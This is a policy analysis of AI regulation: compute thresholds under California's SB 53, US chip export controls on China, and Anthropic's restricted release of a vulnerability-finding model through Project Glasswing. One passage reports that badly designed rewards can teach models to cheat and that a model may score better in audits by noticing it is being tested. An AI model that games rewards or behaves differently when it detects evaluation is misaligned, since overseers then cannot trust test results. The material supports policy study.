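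### Signs of research leaving, delays and advantages for large firms

SB 1047 never took effect and the RAISE Act hasn't yet, so most of the American evidence has to come from eleven months of SB 53. There is no good evidence that SB 53 has moved research abroad, though the period is too short to conclude much. A law that mainly requires companies to publish documents gives them little reason to move, and moving wouldn't help a company that still wanted customers in California.

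SB 53 doesn't seem to have delayed releases much either. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between June and September 2026. It might have released them slightly sooner without the law, but three releases in four months make a large delay unlikely.

Europe has a clearer example of a company withholding models. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next models that handle both images and text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The terms for Llama 4 later barred European companies from using its weights. This hurts European researchers, but it is weak evidence against the AI Act, because Meta's stated difficulty in 2024 was with data protection law and the Act's duties for general-purpose models hadn't yet taken effect.

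The American laws don't obviously favour large firms, because their heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The greater danger may be that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and face only the lighter rules. The EU's stricter duties apply regardless of revenue, so a small developer that crossed 10²⁵ operations would need the same kinds of tests as Google. That could help large firms, although there is no good evidence yet that it has.

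Some critics of regulation are fairly content with SB 53. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for addressing demonstrated risks but questions its definition of a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) regards the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. On that view, which models the law covers matters a great deal.

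### The shrinking reach of 10²⁶ operations

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. A threshold is useful only if capable models keep exceeding it. In its guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected more models to cross 10²⁶ operations over time, which would bring more developers under SB 53.

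Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. According to backslashN (2026), in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, a colleague of Kaplan's clarified that the figure includes post-training. This matters because SB 53 also counts post-training.

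A model below the line isn't a frontier model under SB 53, so its developer doesn't have to publish a report on it, even if it is one of the best in the world. The law probably still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained one model above the line counts as a frontier developer, and a commenter in the same discussion guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above it. But Anthropic's status may then depend on one or two models. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would apply to such a developer.

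The calculation of how long a licence could last also gives the time this takes. If a model of a certain ability now needs *C* operations, the legal threshold is *L*, and better algorithms divide the requirement by *a* each year, the threshold stops covering new models of that ability after

t = ln(C / L) / ln(a)

years. The commenter's guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model below 10²⁶ after one year. If they only double in efficiency, it takes about 1.6 years. A threshold of 10²⁵ would last longer, about 3.1 years in the first case and 4.9 in the second.

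Falling computing prices could also have taken models out of SB 1047's scope. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have lowered the bill's threshold for training operations, but the $100 million minimum training cost could have changed only with inflation. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour for $2. Training with 10²⁶ operations then costs about $133 million, and the bill applies. If the price per operation halves, the same training costs about $67 million, and the bill no longer applies. The bill, which opponents considered too strict, would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

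Newsom was therefore right that a law based on size could miss dangerous models, although he later signed one with the same size threshold. A threshold is merely ineffective for the models it misses, but it would backfire if it pushed developers towards a more dangerous way of building models.

Kaplan describes one way this could happen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan warns that such a limit on its own would encourage developers to compensate with more reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, four recent models behaved better the stronger their pretraining was, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67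 for the largest. The sample is small, and the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

The measure can also rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 149 for o3, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by counting operations from both stages of training.

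Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which would bring more of its own and its competitors' models under the law. The EU already uses that figure, and the European Commission can also add a model trained with less computation to the stricter category if it is capable enough. California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

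Another option is to regulate companies by how much computing power they use for AI research in a year, instead of how much goes into one model. Kaplan says computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for that research, since developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. Such a rule would cover a company that ran enormous experiments to produce a small, efficient model, but it would miss a small group that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's.

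## US controls on AI chips for China

Since October 2022, American companies have needed the US government's permission to sell China the most powerful AI chips, which limits what developers there can build. Congress did not require AI developers in the US to get licenses. The chip controls are in practice the largest limit any government has put on AI development. They restrict computing power, unlike controls on access to a finished model, such as the June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models.

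The US government intends the controls to preserve the American lead in AI and keep the chips away from China's military. In the strict sense, the controls backfire only if they leave China with stronger AI than it would have had without them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the restricted chips, called the controls a failure in May 2025. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

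### Chips, licences and chipmaking machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies those trillions of operations by the bit length, is therefore about 15,800. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but these are half as long, so the score stays the same. Exporters need a licence to sell China a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. They also need one for some weaker chips that have high performance for their size, since a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones.

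BIS can judge an application on its merits or start from a "presumption of denial", which makes approval unlikely. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can apply to Nvidia's chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

Other controls cover the machines that make chips. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. In December 2024 BIS tightened the rules on other chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. It also added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

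### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first rules restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as its best chip of the time but exchanges data more slowly. A year after the first rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by no longer considering connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but plenty of memory.

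| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed, gigabytes per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025, later under licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Possible under licence since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H20 is poor for training models, but running them depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read the weights it is using. If those take up 37 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 108 times a second and an H800 about 91 times. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, therefore recommended extending the controls to chips used for running models. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April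 2025 but reversed course that July. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* interpreted American officials as admitting that they allowed the chip only because it was a downgraded product that would hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries remained shut out. The caps would have left fewer spare chips for smugglers to divert. The rule would also have controlled exports of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim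 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that anyone can verify this screening inside China, where companies can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user.

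Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 and then stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who was running the company while Huang was briefly absent that month, gave no reason. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) links the halt to Beijing's own import restrictions.

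Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion.

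### Huawei and the Chinese chip industry

The most worrying version of the backfire argument is that the controls could strengthen Chinese chipmakers. If companies in China can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. China could end up with a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, already describes China as "nanoseconds behind" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says China is nanoseconds behind in chips*).

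Huawei has expanded. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that it would be able to make millions of chips in 2025, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production in 2026. So the controls on memory and equipment partly offset the help that the chip controls give Huawei. Some of its early AI chips also appeared to be Chinese-made but used processors that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had made for an intermediary.

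Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, rejects Huang's claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that Huawei's AI chips that year had 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and he expected this to fall to 2% by 2027 as Nvidia improved faster. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since McGuire's reputation is tied to his policy work and Huang's company sells the chips.

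Estimates of each country's total computing power are rough. In 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a database of AI supercomputers compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and China had about 15%. The database covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide what they own.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary of the analysts' data, says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. Johnson also mentions reports of $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Some of those chips may have gone to China.

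Even so, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered over two million H200s by January 2026, which IFP considers roughly equal to the computing power of one lab the size of OpenAI. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would amount to only 80,000 chips. Orders on that scale suggest that neither Huawei nor smugglers had met the demand.

The controls would backfire through this mechanism if China's total chip supply eventually exceeded what it would have had by continuing to buy from Nvidia. This hasn't happened yet, but it could take a decade to find out whether it will. China had already been subsidising its chip industry heavily since at least 2014, so the controls can be responsible only for any acceleration in the industry's growth. Beijing has also restricted imports of Nvidia's chips. If it would now keep them out anyway, lifting the American controls would not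 restore the sales, although Beijing might never have restricted imports if Washington hadn't first shown that it could cut off the supply.

### DeepSeek and efficient training

Another argument is that scarcity forces Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company. In January 2025 its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day.

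DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, gives these figures:

- The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours in all.
- At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $5.576 million.
- The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion such pieces, called tokens.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and token. For V3 that gives

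6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or a third of the EU's threshold for its stricter duties. Meta had needed about eleven times as many chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. A later paper in *Nature* put the additional reasoning training for R1 at only $294,000.

These are plausible costs for final training runs, but not for developing the models. The V3 report says its figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and chip purchases. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

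DeepSeek is weak evidence that the controls failed. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to be legal under the 2022 rules, so the case mostly shows that those rules had a large gap. DeepSeek's parent company had also bought about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before there were any controls.

To work around the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to moving data and limited how many servers each token's data could be sent to. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could use them too. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a laboratory with five times as many chips still has five times the effective computing power. The controls would backfire only if the shortage of chips led to methods that more than made up for the missing chips and that competitors couldn't copy.

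American developers also have good reason to save computing power. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though no export control required it to.

Efficient training makes the controls easier to avoid. A Chinese company could repeat V3's training in about five months by renting 750 H200s, just within the limit for renting without a licence. Limits on chips can make large training runs difficult but do much less to stop small ones.

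### What Chinese developers say about shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company, but money never had been. He thought Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power to match the best foreign results, because their training methods and their use of data were each about half as efficient. If he was right, a shortage of chips had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than their American competitors.

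Chinese AI developers continued to complain about limited computing power after DeepSeek became famous. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

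A Chinese developer might exaggerate a chip shortage to excuse a weak model or win government support. But admitting that its model lags behind can drive away customers, so claims of a shortage deserve some weight. They are probably the best available evidence that the controls have had an effect. They don't show how large the effect is, since American developers complain about a lack of chips too.

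### A reason to publish weights

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, suggests that Chinese labs publish their models' weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers. Once the weights are public, customers can run the model on their own chips or pay an American cloud company to run it. The developer gains users and influence without needing more chips.

If Ball is right, the controls could weaken Chinese developers and still increase the number of capable models that nobody can withdraw. The controls could then backfire by increasing misuse, even though they would not have backfired in the race with China.

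Lin's account of how Alibaba used its chips fits this explanation. Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, also kept its Qwen3-Max model closed while publishing smaller ones, as Ball's theory would predict. But a company with a good product to sell might do this regardless of its chip supply. Meta published Llama's weights without a similar shortage, and Liang said that publishing helped DeepSeek attract talented staff. A chip shortage is therefore probably one of several reasons for publishing models. Ball's theory would have stronger support if laboratories that obtained many more chips began to withhold their best models.

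### Lost revenue and influence

Huang also argues that the controls deprive American companies of money for research. He has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Nvidia, however, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter in 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that revenue.

Nvidia's loss from missing Chinese sales is smaller than it appears while factories can't keep up with demand, because a chip made for China can take the place of one made for another customer. IFP calculates that each H200 exported to China reduces production of the newer B200 by 1.7 times the H200's processing performance. This argument would fail if Nvidia had spare capacity, but for now there is little sign that the missing sales have slowed its research.

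The argument that the controls could weaken US influence is better. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software. If Chinese developers move to Huawei's software and other countries follow, American companies would lose business and the US government would lose leverage. Developers in China have begun to switch, but Huawei can't export many chips while its Chinese customers are short of them.

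Other countries affected by the controls also bear some of the cost. AIAIAI.FYI reported that by December 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Nvidia had reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. This disruption is a serious drawback, but it would make the controls backfire only if it drove enough customers to Chinese suppliers to strengthen Chinese AI.

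### How far Chinese models trail

One way to measure China's lag is to count the months between a new Chinese model's release and that of the first American model that scored as well on the same tests. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that this lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* gives two other assessments from 2026. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality. Both could be right, because a small difference in test scores can represent several months of progress. Comparisons of public models also leave out stronger ones that developers keep private, and a Chinese model may do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work.

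Many people take a gap of a few months as proof that the controls failed. But a large shortage of computing power should produce only a modest lag when AI is improving quickly. If American developers have *k* times as much effective computing power, and everyone's grows by a factor of *g* each year, Chinese developers reach the same level after

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

years. Amodei's 2023 figures implied that *g* was between 6 and 20. With Epoch AI's estimate of a fivefold American advantage, the lag would be about 6 to 11 months. Controls that halved China's computing power would add only three to five months to it. This calculation assumes that both sides know the same methods and devote the same share of their chips to training. Distillation from American models could make the lag shorter still.

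Nobody can observe how far China would lag behind the United States in AI without the controls. Suppose the lag is now seven months. If it would have been three months without the controls, they gained the United States four months. If it would have been seven anyway, they were ineffective, and if it would have been ten, they backfired.

History doesn't settle which is true. In August 2022, two months before the controls, Tsinghua University published a model that roughly matched GPT-3, which was then over two years old. The gap has narrowed since, but ChatGPT came out almost two months after the controls, and Chinese companies then began investing far more in language models. They might have caught up faster without the controls.

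Better evidence would have to come from each mechanism separately:

| Mechanism | Would suggest the controls are ineffective | Would suggest they are counterproductive |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | Chinese, smuggled and rented chips fully replace the missing ones | China ends up with more computing power than if it had kept buying from Nvidia |
| Efficient methods | Developers get equally good models from fewer chips | Scarcity leads to better models overall, through methods American developers can't copy |
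| Revenue and influence | Nvidia loses sales, but AI progress in both countries stays the same | American chip research slows, or Huawei's foreign sales help China overtake it |
| Open weights | Chinese developers would have published the same models anyway | Developers publish dangerous models because they can't serve them, and misuse increases |

The November 2026 rule may test the first column. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut Chinese customers back below the limit. If Chinese developers then postpone models or ration their services, they probably depended on the rented chips. If nothing changes, either they had enough chips elsewhere or the rule was easy to evade. Evidence for the second column would take longer to appear, since Huawei and its suppliers need years to build factories.

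## Claude Mythos Preview and access for selected defenders

Chip controls limit who can build a powerful model, but a developer can also limit who uses one, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. This general-purpose model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

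Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

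Mythos Preview found, for example, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

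Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the model's hacking skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Other developers were training their models in the same areas, so Anthropic had good reason to expect similar models from them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview independently. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It also warned that its simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones, partly because nobody was defending them.

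### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for giving defenders the model first goes roughly like this:

1. Software contains many undiscovered flaws. An attacker may need only one of them, while a defender has to repair nearly all.
2. Finding and exploiting serious flaws used to take rare skill, which protected a lot of badly written software. A capable model makes the search cheap and removes much of that protection.
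3. Other companies will soon have such models and may release them without good safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many to have them within 6 to 12 months.
4. Defenders who get a model early can find the flaws that attackers would later find with a similar one.
5. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. The head start therefore helps only as far as repairs arrive before comparable models spread.

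A simple calculation shows how demanding the last step is. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, defenders repair a share *q* of them, and attackers have a probability *f* of finding each one that remains. The chance that attackers find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f(1 − q))ᴺ

With 100 flaws, no repairs and a 1% chance of finding each, attackers succeed 63% of the time. If a new model makes them 20 times better at finding flaws and defenders have repaired 90%, attackers succeed 87% of the time, so defenders are worse off than before. They have to repair 95% of the flaws to bring the attackers' success rate back to 63%. In general, if attackers become *k* times better, defenders must repair a share of 1 − 1/k to stay as safe as they were.

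This is too pessimistic in some respects. Attackers often need to combine several flaws, as Mythos Preview did with Linux, so repairing one can stop the whole attack. The formula also treats the repaired flaws as a random selection, but defenders using a similar model will tend to find the ones attackers would have found.

However, the formula assumes that a repair protects everyone at once. In practice, publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users take weeks to install it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Faster discovery can therefore put people who are slow to update at greater risk, even when the software company does everything right.

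### What partners found and what maintainers repaired

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but the number appears to be substantial. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, and one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

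Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported its findings to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It publishes a running count and a ledger of individual findings, so outsiders can follow the work. The May figures for reports and repairs come from the count as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

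| | Partners, 22 May | Open source, 22 May | Open source, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | More than 10,000, all rated high or critical | 23,019 possible flaws of any severity | 37,966 possible flaws of any severity |
| Reported to maintainers | Mostly in partners' own software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | No total published | 97 | 629 |

In November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined the ledger and concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings". After he removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 flaws remained. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms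 Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total of possible flaws had grown by almost 12,000 since early September, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15.

In *Glasswing*, a German reply to VulnCheck, Cornelißen (2026) accepts these figures but disputes what they mean. Anthropic counts 629 repairs because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The ledger also leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products. The totals of 10,000 flaws found and 217 fixed cover different software, so it would be wrong to say that Glasswing fixed only 217 of the 10,000.

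Even the higher figure is low. Between the two dates in the table, maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the reports still open in November. Some of those reports are duplicates or mistakes, so the true backlog is smaller, but a head start of 6 to 12 months would still be far too short to clear it.

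The delay comes mainly from people's limited time, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else. By May, several maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pays outside firms to check findings, and they confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, though that figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this check, some because maintainers asked for every finding.

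Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had published 34. Of those, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. One project can't represent 680, but his experience suggests that unchecked reports contain many more mistakes than checked ones. According to Cornelißen, curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because so many arrive from all sources. This saves work but shows attackers the flaws before anyone has fixed them.

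Giving defenders the model could leave software less safe if false reports delayed important repairs for long enough, but nobody has shown that this has happened. Garrity found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, only two of which attackers were known to have exploited. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect few exploited flaws if repairs had arrived in time, so the number doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

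In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos Preview, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. For open-source software, paying more maintainers would probably have done more good than finding flaws faster. Anthropic donated only $4 million, compared with the $100 million it set aside for using Mythos Preview.

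### Whom Glasswing left out

Most of the launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies. Small security firms had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks without the model those companies were using, and regional hospitals had no access to it. Jeremy Howard predicted something close to this in 2023, when he argued that restrictions would leave powerful organisations with the full model and most defenders without it.

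A repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people who never use the model. If Anthropic could safely give access to only 50 organisations, it made sense to choose those whose software the most people use. But this argument doesn't cover software that a hospital commissioned for itself, or a network that its staff set up badly, because nobody at a company like Microsoft will find those mistakes.

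On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group included more providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. The expansion still left out most countries, and Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

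Another objection is that withholding Mythos Preview achieved little because weaker models could find many of the same flaws. There is good evidence that they could. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious. It had also found more than 500 unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. VulnCheck notes that a group called AISLE found and repaired a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites research in which small models that people can run themselves performed competitively at breaking into test systems.

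Anthropic concedes that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The jump at Mozilla from 22 flaws to 271 supports this, although Mozilla may also have searched longer or with better tools. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a standard test of exploiting real flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

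This objection also weakens the complaint about unfair access, because critics can't easily claim both that Mythos Preview was nothing special and that withholding it from smaller defenders did serious damage. If a public model with good tools finds most of the same flaws, the excluded hospital has lost little. If Mythos Preview was far better, exclusion hurt defenders more, but a public release would also have helped attackers more.

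DeepLearning.AI's article compares the launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it, but acknowledges that the caution may be justified. Anthropic benefited from the attention, but outside testers confirmed the danger much sooner than they did for GPT-2. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the British attack simulation, in 2 of 10 attempts. It did so within weeks of Mythos Preview, so if anything, others caught up sooner than forecast.

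Releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards in April would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, when many of the flaws it could find had no fix. There is no sign that withholding it led to more attacks than releasing it would have. It is unknown how many attacks withholding it prevented, and the defenders' head start ended once people could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability.

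### A public version with safeguards

Anthropic wrote in its 2 June announcement that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. A US government order soon suspended access to both.

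If someone asks Fable 5 for help with certain risky kinds of hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter that redirects these requests can be rather crude, because a person whose harmless request is caught still gets a reasonable answer. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filter would catch some legitimate security work.

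After Anthropic released Fable 5, everyone could use the model for ordinary work. The company now had to decide who could use it for hacking, rather than who could use it at all.

### Who chooses the trusted

Anthropic chose the Glasswing members itself. Its main test for the June group was whether a successful attack on an organisation's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

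A test based on the number of people affected favours large organisations, and Anthropic has commercial ties to some of them. The launch partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Nothing suggests that Anthropic admitted them for that reason, since any sensible list of critical software companies would include all three. The conflict of interest matters more in borderline cases, such as a small security company that competes with a partner, because outsiders can't check why Anthropic turned such a company down.

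One argument for keeping the list short is that each added member gives attackers another possible way in. If each member had a one in a thousand chance each year of letting an attacker use its account (an invented figure), the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000. A programme for hundreds of thousands of people can't rely on choosing trustworthy ones. It has to assume that attackers will get into some accounts, and be able to detect and close them. Anthropic can do this because members use the model on hosted servers and don't have the weights.

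In October Anthropic replaced the single list with three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and Glasswing members moved to the level called Specialized Access. This is fairer to a small firm, which can now apply without being responsible for software that 100 million people use. But Anthropic still sets the rules and decides who meets them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

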